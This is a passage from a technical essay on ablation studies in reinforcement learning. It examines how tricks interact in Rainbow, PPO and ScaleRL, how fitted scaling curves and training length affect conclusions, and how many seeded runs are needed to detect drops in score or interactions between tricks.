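Even that finding did not hold in every setup. Schmidt and Schmied (2021), in *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow*, saw no benefit from squared error in their faster version of the agent, which used a larger network, bigger batches and a learning rate four times higher. They trained it for 10 million frames per game, a twentieth of the original length, and found that removing distributional learning made no significant difference. This is consistent with the original Rainbow ablation, where the agents with and without distributional learning performed alike for the first 40 million frames, so someone training for 200 million frames could not rely on the same simplification.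 Schmidt and Schmied left distributional learning out of their final agent, which still reached a median of 206 percent on 53 games, against 231 percent for the original Rainbow after 200 million frames.

### A later bundle built on Rainbow

Clark, Towers and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond The Rainbow*, made six further additions to Rainbow, including a larger network called Impala, a pooling layer that shrinks the network's output, and a newer distributional method with no fixed range. Another addition, Munchausen learning, adds a term to the reward that depends on how likely the policy was to choose the action. Its target averages over the possible next actions instead of picking the highest-valued one. This makes double Q-learning redundant, so Clark and colleagues dropped it. No ablation is needed to show the redundancy, because it follows from the formula.

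They removed the additions one at a time on five Atari games, with four seeds each. Their main score is the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of results, on a scale where 1 is human level. The full agent scored 7.7. Including the Impala network raised the score by 142 percent, so the agent must have scored about 3.2 without it. Rainbow with only the Impala network added scored 6.3.

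These figures are almost enough to test tricks by both addition and removal. We can treat Impala as one trick and the other five additions, along with the accompanying changes in settings, as another. If plain Rainbow scores R, the interaction is 7.7 − 6.3 − 3.2 + R, or R − 1.8. But Clark and colleagues list two scores for plain Rainbow, both apparently from other implementations. The full version scored 3.6, which gives an interaction of +1.8 and makes Impala and the other additions look complementary. A compact version from the Dopamine software library, which omits three of the six original tricks, scored 1.3, which gives −0.5 and makes them look redundant.

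The training setup can matter as much as the largest trick. When Clark and colleagues gave their agent information about lost lives, its score rose from 7.7 to 12.2, about as much as it fell when they removed Impala. Hessel and colleagues treated the loss of a life as the end of a game, but the main experiments in *Beyond The Rainbow* did not use information about lost lives. Differences between the two papers' results may therefore reflect this choice as well as the tricks.

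Removing either of two tricks raised the score. One was the pooling layer, and the other was running 64 copies of the game in parallel with fewer, larger updates. Clark and colleagues kept both to save computation. Without the parallel games, training would have taken more than four times as long, and the pooling layer cut the number of parameters by 77 percent. A higher score after removal is a reason to discard a trick only if the trick was meant to raise the score.

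They also tried using noisy layers and random actions together. The Rainbow experiments used only one or the other for exploration, so adding or removing noisy layers would not have tested this combination. In Double Dunk, an agent with noisy layers alone scored 0, while one with both scored 23. Random actions hurt in two other games that required precise control, so the final agent used both methods for the first half of training and noisy layers alone for the second.

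Removing the dueling network again made no significant difference, though they tested this in only one game. They kept the network partly for continuity with Rainbow.

### PPO and the changes that its paper barely mentioned

Adding and removing tricks can reveal interactions only among the tricks tested. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed how much this can miss by comparing PPO with its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). Both algorithms limit how far the policy can move in one update. TRPO explicitly constrains the change in action probabilities, while PPO uses clipping, which researchers widely credited for PPO's better results.

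Engstrom and colleagues found nine further changes in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely described, if at all, and that the TRPO baselines lacked. Several rescale or clip the rewards and the agent's observations. Others change the network's starting weights and activation function, lower the learning rate during training, or limit the size of updates to the policy and the value model.

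The researchers then trained both algorithms with and without these extras on three simulated robots, using at least 80 agents for each score. The last three rows below are calculated from those scores. Their margins combine the scores' 95 percent intervals, assuming independent errors.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without extras | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
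| PPO without extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| Gain from PPO's update, without extras | −56 | 99 | 88 |
| Gain from PPO's update, with extras | 242 | 47 | −224 |
| Interaction | 298 ± 219 | −52 ± 221 | −312 ± 60 |

Ordinary PPO scores 501 points more than ordinary TRPO on Walker2d. Switching to PPO's update adds at most 242 points, but someone who knew only about the clipping would credit it with all 501. On Humanoid, PPO scores 220 points more, but the new update adds 88 points without the extras and subtracts 224 with them. Both effects are well outside the margin of error, so the same change helps in one recipe and hurts in another. The Hopper data show no clear interaction.

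Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the extras mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The largest effects on all three tasks support that conclusion. They also wrote that the core algorithm did not seem to affect reward significantly once the extras were fixed, which understates the 224-point difference on Humanoid.

The comparison between the four versions is not perfectly clean, because PPO used the standard set of extras, while Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best set for TRPO and also let its constraint change during training. Some of TRPO's advantage on Humanoid could come from that search. They also searched for the best extras for a version of PPO without clipping, which scored 831, much closer to ordinary PPO's 806 than to TRPO's 1,030. The search alone therefore may not explain the gap, although the lack of clipping may also have affected that version's score.

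It also tests clipping. Removing clipping made little difference on Humanoid, but on Walker2d it lowered the score from 3,292 to 2,867, even after the search over extras. Clipping seems to have helped on some tasks, though less than its reputation suggested.

Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four of the nine extras on Walker2d and Humanoid, with five seeds and a search over learning rates for each combination. Reward scaling, weight initialization and learning rate decay each had a significant effect, and the best results required all three. The team didn't have enough compute to include the other five extras.

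Unlisted changes can also mislead someone who tests every listed trick by both addition and removal. If the unlisted changes stay on in every run, the measured effect of PPO's update on Humanoid is −224 whether the update is added or removed, and neither test can detect how the update interacts with those changes. If the baseline instead comes from older code without the unlisted changes, the apparent gain from the new update is +220, because it includes their effect.

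One safeguard is to switch off every listed trick in the new code and compare the result with the baseline's published score. A gap larger than the noise suggests unlisted changes or a difference in how the two groups measured performance. A match is less conclusive, because unlisted changes can have little effect on the baseline but still matter once the tricks are on. The experimenter therefore also needs to compare the two sets of code and settings line by line. VAPO's published settings aren't enough for this, because a paper may barely mention changes that are in the code, like PPO's nine extras.

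## Choosing training length and model size: the ScaleRL removals

A leave-one-out ablation compares runs at the point where the experimenter stops them. The gap between their scores can grow, shrink or change sign if training continues. Rainbow's distributional component, for instance, made no visible difference until about 40 million frames.

Removing a trick that only speeds up learning lowers scores temporarily, because the run without it eventually catches up. If the trick raises the level at which scores flatten out, the drop lasts. Some tricks slow learning but raise that level, so removing them seems to help in a short run but hurts in a long one.

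Khatri and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart by comparing curves fitted to each run. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), mainly on an 8-billion-parameter model. They first tested changes on a baseline, then combined the best ones into ScaleRL, and then removed them from ScaleRL one at a time in much longer runs.

### A curve with a ceiling

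The curves describe the pass rate, meaning the fraction of sampled answers that are correct, on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training set. The model answered each problem 16 times after every 100 training steps. The pass rate R after C GPU-hours follows

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the run would approach with unlimited compute. The midpoint, C_mid, is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. The efficiency exponent, B, controls how steeply the curve rises. Rearranging the formula gives

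(R − R₀) / (A − R) = (C/C_mid)^B.

The left side is the gain so far divided by the gain still to come. Doubling the compute multiplies this ratio by 2^B, or about 3.8 for ScaleRL, whose fitted B is 1.92.

Khatri and colleagues left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of most fits, because the pass rate climbs almost in a straight line during roughly the first pass through the training problems. They then paired each ceiling from 0.45 to 0.80, in steps of 0.005, with 100 possible midpoints, found the best B for each pair, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

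The ScaleRL researchers preferred a saturating curve to the power law used for pretraining. They fitted both to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run. When they left out the first 1,500 hours, the power law predicted a ceiling of 1.0, or perfect accuracy, but when they left out the first 5,000, it predicted 0.74. The saturating curve predicted 0.645 both times, close to the level at which the run flattened out.

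Which batch size scores higher can depend on how long the runs train. With a batch size of 768, ScaleRL's curve has a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours and a ceiling of 0.610. With a batch size of 2,048, the midpoint is 10,909 GPU-hours, B is 1.70 and the ceiling is 0.645. If both runs start from a pass rate of 0.30, the larger batch is 7 percentage points behind at 16,000 GPU-hours and almost 3 points ahead at 100,000. The curves cross at about 38,000 GPU-hours, or at about 45,000 if the starting pass rate is 0.20 and 30,000 if it is 0.40. Anyone who compared only the scores at 16,000 GPU-hours would reject the larger batch.

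Khatri and colleagues found that runs with smaller batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their pass rate on the held-out training problems was still rising. A drop in A therefore may not match the drop on a test such as AIME.

### Predicting the second half of a run

For the removal experiments, Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of each run, extrapolated it to 16,000, and compared it with the actual results. The predictions matched closely for both the full recipe and the versions with one trick removed. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours also predicted the results up to 100,000.

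These tests are easier to pass than they sound. According to its fitted curve, ScaleRL had made 90 percent of its total gain by 8,000 GPU-hours and 97 percent by 16,000. Given a starting pass rate of 0.30, the step from 90 to 97 percent raises the pass rate by about 2 percentage points, so a forecast of no change after 8,000 GPU-hours would have been off by only that much. The longest run went from 93 to 98 percent of its gain between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, a rise of less than 2 points.

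The second half of a run can still reveal a late collapse, as when the version of GRPO that Khatri and colleagues tested became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. But a successful forecast on the flat part of the curve is weak evidence of how well the method would predict the ceiling of a run that stopped halfway up.

### FP32 and CISPO in both directions

Many of the tests on the baseline stopped that early. Khatri and colleagues ran most of them for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours because some versions became unstable after that. Two changes raised the fitted ceiling by a large margin.

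The first was FP32 precision, the use of 32-bit numbers in the layer that produces token probabilities. The machines that generate answers run different software from those that train the model, so the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The loss depends on the ratio of these probabilities, so it is sensitive to these differences. Adding FP32 precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61.

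The second was a loss called CISPO. It caps the ratio and uses it as a weight, so every token contributes to the update, whereas DAPO's clipping drops some tokens. In the baseline tests, CISPO clearly beat DAPO's loss, as did GSPO, which computes one ratio for a whole answer.

The removals gave a different picture. Each ran for 16,000 GPU-hours on 80 GPUs, or a little over eight days. Khatri and colleagues made these replacements, among others:

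| Part of ScaleRL | Replacement |
|---|---|
| CISPO loss | DAPO's clipped loss |
| FP32 precision at the output layer | Lower precision |
| PipelineRL, which sends new weights to the generating machines after every update | Alternating between generation and training, with eight updates per batch |
| Loss averaged over all tokens in a question's answers | Loss averaged within each answer first |
| Advantage normalization across the batch | Normalization within each question's group |
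| Leaving out questions whose answers all earn the same reward | Keeping them in the batch |
| Forced interruption of long answers | A penalty for long answers |

The full recipe and these seven removals used 128,000 GPU-hours in total. The last row is a swap between two alternatives, since the baseline also interrupted long answers.

None of the removals changed A by more than the error margin of 0.02. Removing CISPO or FP32 precision hardly affected the full recipe's ceiling, although both had made a large difference to the baseline. Khatri and colleagues concluded that the components mostly affected how quickly the model learned. With the same ceiling for all the runs, B was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO's loss.

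The error margin comes from three runs of the full recipe, whose fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 in either direction. Khatri and colleagues rounded this up to 0.02 and used the same margin for the other recipes, though a less stable recipe could easily vary more. The margin is also wide enough to hide small effects. If seven tricks each raised the ceiling by 0.015, removing any one of them would look harmless.

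### Comparing efficiency at a common ceiling

A curve with a higher ceiling and a smaller B can often fit the same scores as one with a lower ceiling and a larger B. This trade-off appears in four ScaleRL runs that used the same total batch size but different numbers of answers per question.

| Answers per question | Ceiling A | Exponent B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.585 | 2.44 |
| 24 | 0.590 | 2.22 |
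| 32 | 0.595 | 2.07 |
| 16 | 0.610 | 1.92 |

Khatri and colleagues described these four curves as essentially the same, but B ranges from 1.92 to 2.44 and falls whenever A rises. Comparing the raw values of B would therefore suggest large differences in efficiency that may not exist. For the removals, they averaged A across the runs, refitted every curve with that average as the ceiling, and compared the new values of B.

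This makes the exponents comparable but assumes that the ceilings are equal. Near the ceiling, a small error in that assumption has a large effect on the exponent. Suppose the pass rate has risen from 0.30 to 0.60. The gain so far is 30 times the remaining gain if the ceiling is 0.61, but only 15 times if it is 0.62. The difference between 2.01 and 1.77 could therefore partly reflect a small difference in ceilings. Khatri and colleagues said it was difficult to estimate an error margin for B, so it is also hard to tell how much of that difference is noise.

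Even if the difference is real, it is modest. If the two runs have the same midpoint, the one with DAPO's loss needs about 16 percent more compute to reach 90 percent of its gain. A recipe with a smaller B can still be faster if it reaches its midpoint sooner.

### Interaction or training length?

FP32 precision provides the sharpest contrast between adding and removing.

| Other tricks in the recipe | Run length in GPU-hours | A without FP32 | A with FP32 |
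|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | About 3,500 to 6,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| The rest of ScaleRL | 16,000 | Within 0.02 of 0.61 | 0.61 |

Taken at face value, the four ceilings give an interaction of about −0.09 between FP32 precision and the rest of ScaleRL. Either one alone raises the ceiling to about 0.61, and using both raises it no further.

The recipe may tolerate lower precision because it uses CISPO, under which a numerical error in the ratio only changes a token's weight. Under DAPO's loss, the same error can push the token past the clipping limit and remove it from the update. Wolfe points out in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* that the experiments included no separate correction for the mismatch between the generating and training software. Such a correction might have made FP32 precision less valuable to the baseline as well.

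But the two rows of the table also differ in training length. A correctly fitted ceiling should not depend on when a run stops, though the short runs gave the fit much less data. With about 150 GPU-hours between measurements, a run of 3,500 GPU-hours has only about 13 usable scores after the first 1,500 hours, and the fit must estimate three unknowns from them. ScaleRL itself had made only about 65 percent of its gain by 3,500 GPU-hours. The error margin of 0.02 comes from much longer runs, so it probably understates the uncertainty here.

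Instability could also lower the baseline's fitted ceiling. The baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when the length limit was cutting off more than 10 percent of its answers. If the coming failure had already begun to flatten its scores, the fitted curve would have leveled off too low. The baseline remained stable for about 6,000 GPU-hours with FP32 precision and about 7,000 with CISPO. Part of the apparent rise in the ceiling may therefore come from greater stability.

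The removal runs also passed through 3,500 GPU-hours, so comparing them with the additions at that point would help to separate the two explanations. If removing FP32 precision from ScaleRL had lowered performance only slightly by then, an interaction would be the better explanation. If there was a large gap between the runs with and without it that closed later, training length would be more likely.

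Another useful experiment would be to train for 16,000 GPU-hours with both CISPO and FP32 precision removed. If each makes up for the absence of the other, removing either one alone would look harmless, but removing both would cause a large drop. The published removals revert only one component at a time, so they can't rule this out.

In their ICLR 2026 slides, Khatri and colleagues still list CISPO and FP32 precision as changes that raise the ceiling. Both changes raise it for their baseline, but the removals do not show that either does so for ScaleRL on the 8-billion-parameter model.

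### The case for keeping redundant tricks

Khatri and colleagues argue that a component which seems redundant in one recipe can still matter in another setting. Their main evidence is that removing FP32 precision from ScaleRL hurt performance more on Llama-4 Scout than on the 8-billion-parameter model, where the drop was small. Scout is larger and is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, so the result can't show whether size or architecture made precision matter. It is also only one comparison, and the error margin comes from the smaller model.

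GSPO is further evidence that small models can be misleading. It did almost as well as CISPO in the baseline tests, so scores on the 8-billion-parameter model alone would have made the two losses look nearly interchangeable. But GSPO runs sometimes diverged in longer experiments. Khatri and colleagues could recover on the 8-billion-parameter model by restarting from an earlier checkpoint, but restarting did not help on the larger Scout model.

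CISPO also needed less tuning. Setting its cap to 4, 5 or 8 made no significant difference, whereas changing the upper clipping limit in DAPO's loss changed the ceiling. This is a good reason to prefer CISPO even if a well-tuned DAPO loss can match it. The result of removing CISPO therefore depends on the clipping limit in the loss that replaces it.

The argument from stability is weaker for any single component. The baseline failed early, but the recipes with one component removed followed their predicted curves to 16,000 GPU-hours, so removing any one of those components did not make ScaleRL unstable on this model. The components may protect against the same failures, in which case removing several at once would be risky.

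Almost any trick might matter in some other setting, so that possibility alone is a poor reason to keep one. Khatri and colleagues have direct evidence for keeping FP32 precision on Scout, and good practical reasons for choosing CISPO. For components such as batch-level normalization, their only evidence is the small efficiency differences on the 8-billion-parameter model. Someone training that model could probably drop one of these components, but would need a new run to check the effect of dropping two.

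### Later tests of the curve

Work since ScaleRL has found that such curves are useful but that the ceiling is often hard to estimate. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a theoretical justification for two curves, a saturating one like ScaleRL's and a log-linear one, in which the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles and never reaches a ceiling. Both are approximations that hold over part of a run. The paper also tested how well fitted curves predicted scores later in training, and found that reliability depended on the training data and the benchmark. If a curve with a ceiling and a curve without one fit the same scores equally well, those scores can't determine the ceiling A.

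One alternative is to compare scores at a fixed amount of compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) does this because most of its runs cover only the early part of the curve, before scores flatten. A drop measured this way may not persist with longer training, but measuring it does not require extrapolating a ceiling.

Fits can be more dependable when runs are long. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), removing the last 30 percent of the data lowered the fitted ceiling by only 1.6 percent, and dropping a random half produced a standard deviation of 1.1 percent. Even so, the paper describes fitted curves as an additional way to compare algorithms, not a substitute for long runs. Its score was the cumulative solve rate, which is probably smoother than the current model's accuracy.

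Runs that collapse need different treatment because a rising curve does not describe them. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses the highest score before the collapse as the ceiling. *VAPO* similarly reports the maximum score of its run without value pretraining. A peak score does not estimate what the recipe would achieve with more training, so a table that includes both peaks and fitted ceilings needs to label each score as one or the other.

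Efficiency also depends on how compute is measured. Wolfe notes that the same training can take very different amounts of time in different software, so GPU-hours are not a consistent unit. For example, in the software used for ScaleRL, the extra draws in DAPO's dynamic sampling could leave some machines waiting for others. Khatri and colleagues instead used a larger batch and discarded the uninformative questions. In software without that bottleneck, dynamic sampling might have looked more efficient.

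Finally, the best settings change with compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in training compute. *IsoCompute Playbook* found that the best number of answers per question grows with the compute budget and then levels off. ScaleRL's curves barely changed between 8 and 32 answers, but that is a narrow range at one batch size. Removing VAPO's group sampling reduces the number of answers per question from 16 to one. The resulting drop in performance could therefore be larger or smaller at a different compute budget, even if the rest of the recipe stayed the same.

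## How many training runs each removal needs

Two training runs of the same recipe usually end with different scores. This training noise limits how small a drop an ablation can detect. If repeated runs typically differ by a point or so, a 1-point gap between one run with a trick and one run without it is weak evidence that the trick had any effect.

### Where training noise comes from

The most obvious source of variation between runs is the random seed, and reinforcement learning can amplify its effect. The model trains on its own answers, whereas in supervised training the data stay the same whatever the model does. A lucky answer in one step changes the weights, which changes the answers in the next step, and small early differences can grow this way over thousands of steps.

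Training runs with the same seed can still differ. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and a tiny change in a probability can change which token the model samples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives code for fixing the seeds in the PyTorch library, but warns that PyTorch's deterministic mode can slow training and may not cover every operation. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined sources of noise like these one at a time, whereas earlier work had measured only their combined effect.

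Timing adds noise to the training of language-model agents. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the OpenThoughts-Agent project, in which an 8-billion-parameter model learned to solve programming tasks inside isolated virtual computers. The system generated attempts while training continued, so an attempt could come from weights up to 16 steps old, and any attempt that ran out of time earned no reward. A slow server could therefore affect which attempts entered an update and what reward they received.

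Even a perfectly repeatable run would give only one of the scores that its recipe can produce. Using the same seed for both recipes in a comparison doesn't remove this variation, because the two models start to sample different answers once removing the trick has changed an update.

Testing one trained model many times doesn't show how well a second run of the same recipe would have done. In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran each trained model ten times on each of 25 tasks, for 250 attempts per model, but did no retraining between attempts. Their results therefore measure how reliably each trained model solves the tasks.

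### Five seeds in deep reinforcement learning

Results from a handful of runs can be misleading. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the same TRPO agent ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, averaged over the whole of training, gave p = 0.0016, which means a difference that large should almost never arise by chance.

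That p-value makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and about six of those splits should show a significant difference at the 5 percent level by chance alone. So the experiment shows that five seeds can mislead, but not how often.

The same paper shows that the amount of noise depends on the task. The 95 percent interval for PPO's average score ran from 1,920 to 4,165 on HalfCheetah, but only from 2,589 to 2,847 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Someone who measured the noise on Hopper and assumed the same for HalfCheetah would have run far too few seeds. Henderson and colleagues also criticized training several agents and reporting only the best few.

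*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compared two algorithms with the same true performance on HalfCheetah, using five seeds for each. Two statistical methods wrongly indicated a difference. Welch's t-test, which allows the two arms to have different amounts of noise, gave p = 0.031. A bootstrap interval, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed runs, put the difference between 259 and 1,564 points. *VAPO* and ScaleRL used fewer than five seeds for every removal.

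Later work favored intervals over pass-or-fail tests. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) collected 100 runs of several algorithms on each of 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from these runs to see how much results like those in published papers would vary. They recommended reporting an interquartile mean with a bootstrap interval, resampling the runs separately within each game. An interval is more useful than a p-value in an ablation table because it shows how large a drop the runs could have missed.

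### Calculating the number of runs

Suppose that repeated runs of a recipe have a standard deviation of s points, and that each arm has n independent runs. The average score of an arm then has variance s²/n. The estimated drop is the difference between two such averages, so its variance is

s²/n + s²/n = 2s²/n.

The square root of this, s√(2/n), is the standard error of the drop. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level counts a drop as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to succeed 80 percent of the time (80 percent power), the true drop d has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. This gives d = 2.80 × s√(2/n), or

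n = 2 × 2.80² × (s/d)² ≈ 15.7 (s/d)².

The formula treats s as known, but the experimenter usually has to estimate it from the same runs. The test then needs a higher threshold, taken from the t-distribution. Adding one run to each arm roughly compensates if each arm has ten or more runs, but the correction is relatively larger with fewer. The table gives the results for s = 1 point.

| True drop | Runs per arm, simple formula | Runs per arm, with s estimated | Chance that one run per arm detects it, with s known |
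|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 15.7 | 17 | 11% |
| 2 points | 3.9 | 6 | 29% |
| 5 points | 0.6 | 3 | 94% |

The last column makes single runs look better than they are because it assumes that someone has already measured s, which can't be estimated from one run per arm. Comparing single runs can also get the direction of the effect wrong. If a trick adds 1 point on average and s is 1, the run without the trick will score higher about a quarter of the time.

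Single runs also exaggerate the drops that are large enough to detect. With s = 1 and one run per arm, a measured drop has to exceed 2.8 points to be distinguishable from zero. If the true drop is 1 point, the estimates that clear this threshold average about 3.4. A paper that highlights only its clearest drops will therefore tend to overstate them.

The number of runs is proportional to the square of s/d, so detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, does the same calculation with a measured standard deviation of about 5 points and gets 16 runs per arm for a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and 99 for a 2-point gain.

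These numbers are for showing that a trick helps. Someone who wants to simplify a recipe has to show that removing the trick does little harm. A statistically insignificant drop doesn't show this, because with two noisy runs, removing even a valuable trick can produce one. The experimenter should instead choose a tolerable loss, Δ, and check that the confidence interval for the drop excludes anything larger. If the trick does nothing, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level needs about 12.4 (s/Δ)² runs per arm to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a loss larger than Δ. For a tolerance of 1 point and s = 1, that is about 13 runs per arm, nearly as many as it takes to show that a trick is worth a point.

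A table with seven removals covers eight recipes, counting the full one, so running each recipe 17 times takes 136 runs. If each run took 16,000 GPU-hours, as each ScaleRL removal did, the total would be about 2.2 million GPU-hours, more than five times the compute of the whole ScaleRL study.

### Interactions need many more runs

An interaction is harder to measure than a drop because it combines four average scores instead of two. With n runs of each recipe, the variance of the estimate is 4s²/n, twice that of a drop. Detecting an interaction the same size as a drop therefore takes twice as many runs per recipe and twice as many recipes, or four times as many runs in total. If the interaction is half the size of the drop, it takes 16 times as many, because the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size.

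If s = 1, detecting a 2-point drop takes about 8 runs in total and detecting a 1-point interaction takes about 126, before correcting for an estimated s. Subtracting a trick's add-one gain from its drop gives the same variance as the interaction, because it also uses four recipes. Even with at least 80 agents behind each score, the sign of the interaction on Hopper was unclear in the earlier comparison of PPO and TRPO.

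An ablation that can barely detect the drop in score from removing a single trick is unlikely to detect interactions between tricks, unless they are as large as those in the VAPO table.

### One lucky control run affects every row

A leave-one-out table compares every removal with the same control, the full recipe. If the control run scores 1 point above the recipe's true average, every drop in the table is 1 point too large. With one run per recipe and equal noise, the errors in any two drops have a correlation of one half. The drops can therefore look like independent results that agree, even though much of the agreement comes from the shared control run.

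Chance variation in the control's score shifts every trick's measured drop by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how the tricks rank. But a control that scores high by chance makes useless tricks look slightly useful, and one that scores low by chance can make useful tricks look harmful.

*Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes VEP-RL, a recipe for models that answer questions about images. It changes how strongly each answer and each token counts in training, using the parts of the image that the model attended to. In the main ablation, on a 9-billion-parameter model, a single run of the full recipe with seed 42 averages 87.88 percent over 14 benchmarks. Two more seeds scored 87.88 and 87.29, for a three-run average of 87.68, which suggests that each drop in the ablation is about 0.2 points too large. The correction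 is minor for the larger drops, but it reduces the smallest drop from removing a component by more than a quarter, from 0.73 to 0.53 points.

A lucky control is more likely when researchers chose the recipe because it scored best. If they train several equally good recipes once each and keep the winner, its score will on average be 0.85 standard deviations too high with three candidates, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. When the candidates differ in quality, the bias is usually smaller but doesn't disappear. Raoof and colleagues trained once on each of eight data sources, and the best run averaged 21.7 percent over three benchmarks. Two near-repeats of that run scored 21.2 and 19.7, so the three runs average 20.9.

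The remedy is to train the chosen recipe again with new seeds and leave the winning run out of the control average. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) give similar advice for hyperparameters in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, since picking the best of many settings from noisy results creates the same bias.

Because every row uses the control, extra runs are worth more there than anywhere else in the table. Suppose there are k removals with n runs each, and n₀ runs of the control. Each drop has variance s²(1/n₀ + 1/n), and the total number of runs is n₀ + kn. For a fixed total, the variance is lowest when

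n₀ = √k × n.

With seven removals, the control should get about 2.6 times as many runs as each removal. Splitting 40 runs equally among the eight recipes gives each estimated drop a standard error of 0.63s, where s is the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe. Giving the control 12 of those runs and each removal four lowers the standard error to 0.58s, which an equal split would need 48 runs to match. It also cuts the correlation between the estimated drops from one half to one quarter.

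When the budget allows only one run per removal, the same rule suggests about three runs of the control. *VAPO* and ScaleRL both used this design. Averaging three control runs reduces the effect of a lucky one, but three runs give a poor estimate of s. If the experimenter has no other information about the noise, a drop has to exceed about five times that estimate to be significant at the 5 percent level. Training all eight recipes twice takes 16 runs instead of ten, but it lowers the threshold to about 2.3 times the estimate, as long as the recipes are about equally noisy and the experimenter can pool their variation into one estimate.

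### Testing several tricks at once

With a 5 percent threshold, each useless trick has a 1 in 20 chance of looking significant. If the tests were independent, seven useless tricks would have a 30 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The shared control lowers this chance somewhat but makes false alarms more likely to appear together, which can make them look more convincing.

Colas and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For seven removals, it raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.69 standard errors. Dunnett's test is designed for comparing several treatments with one control, and its threshold is 2.61 when all arms have the same large number of runs. The difference is small, so Bonferroni is usually good enough. With Bonferroni, the number of runs needed per arm rises from 15.7 (s/d)² to 24.9 (s/d)², so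 detecting a 1-point drop when s = 1 takes about 25 runs per arm.

The correction makes sense for a paper that picks out the most impressive rows of its table and claims that those tricks matter. But it can mislead someone who wants to delete tricks, because a stricter threshold makes more of the useful ones look dispensable. Intervals for the drops help that reader more than a list of which drops passed the threshold.

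### Measured noise in language-model runs

A few recent papers repeat their training runs, so we can replace the hypothetical s with measured values. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to write programs for competitions. Some rewards required a program to pass every test, while others ignored the tests with large inputs and so rewarded programs that were correct but slow. They trained each model size with three seeds for each of three rewards.

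The last column below is 4s, the drop that one run per arm would detect 80 percent of the time if s were known exactly.

| Runs | Score | Standard deviation (points) | Drop detectable with single runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 32B, three seeds | Correct programs | 0.5 or less | Up to 2 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 7B, three seeds | Correct programs | About 0.7 to 1.0 | 3 to 4 |
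| Xiao and colleagues, 9B, three seeds each of DAPO and VEP-RL | Average of 14 benchmarks | 0.32 and 0.34 | 1.3 |
| Raoof and colleagues, 8B, three near-repeats | Averages of two benchmark groups | 0.8 and 1.0 | 3 to 4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 32B, all tests, three seeds | Incorrect programs on hard problems | 3.3 | 13 |
| *What Broke & Why* | Not specified | About 5 | 20 |

Most of these values are much smaller than the 5 points in *What Broke & Why*. They also include some test noise from sampling the answers, so the training noise alone may be even smaller. But the table doesn't support a single value of s for language models, because the same kind of 32B run varied by at most half a point in overall accuracy and by more than 3 points in how often it produced an incorrect program on hard problems.

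A smaller s helps only if the drops don't shrink with it. In the 32B runs, the strict reward and one of the loose rewards gave 61.6 and 61.7 percent correct programs. Confirming a difference that small would take more than 200 runs per arm. On hard problems, though, 17.3 percent of programs failed by exceeding time or memory limits under the loose reward and 8.7 percent under the strict one, with standard deviations of about 1 point. Both comparisons used the same models, but three seeds were plenty for the second.

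For VEP-RL, the gain over DAPO is also large compared with the noise. Using the same three seeds for both recipes, the gains were 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points. Xiao and colleagues treated each seed as a pair and reported a mean gain of 3.15, with a 95 percent interval from 1.64 to 4.65. Sharing seeds did not appear to reduce the noise. The paired gains had a standard deviation of 0.61, while two independent sets of runs with the same spreads would give about 0.47. Pairing can make a comparison more precise if a seed that is lucky for one recipe is also lucky for the other, but three pairs are too few to establish a pattern.

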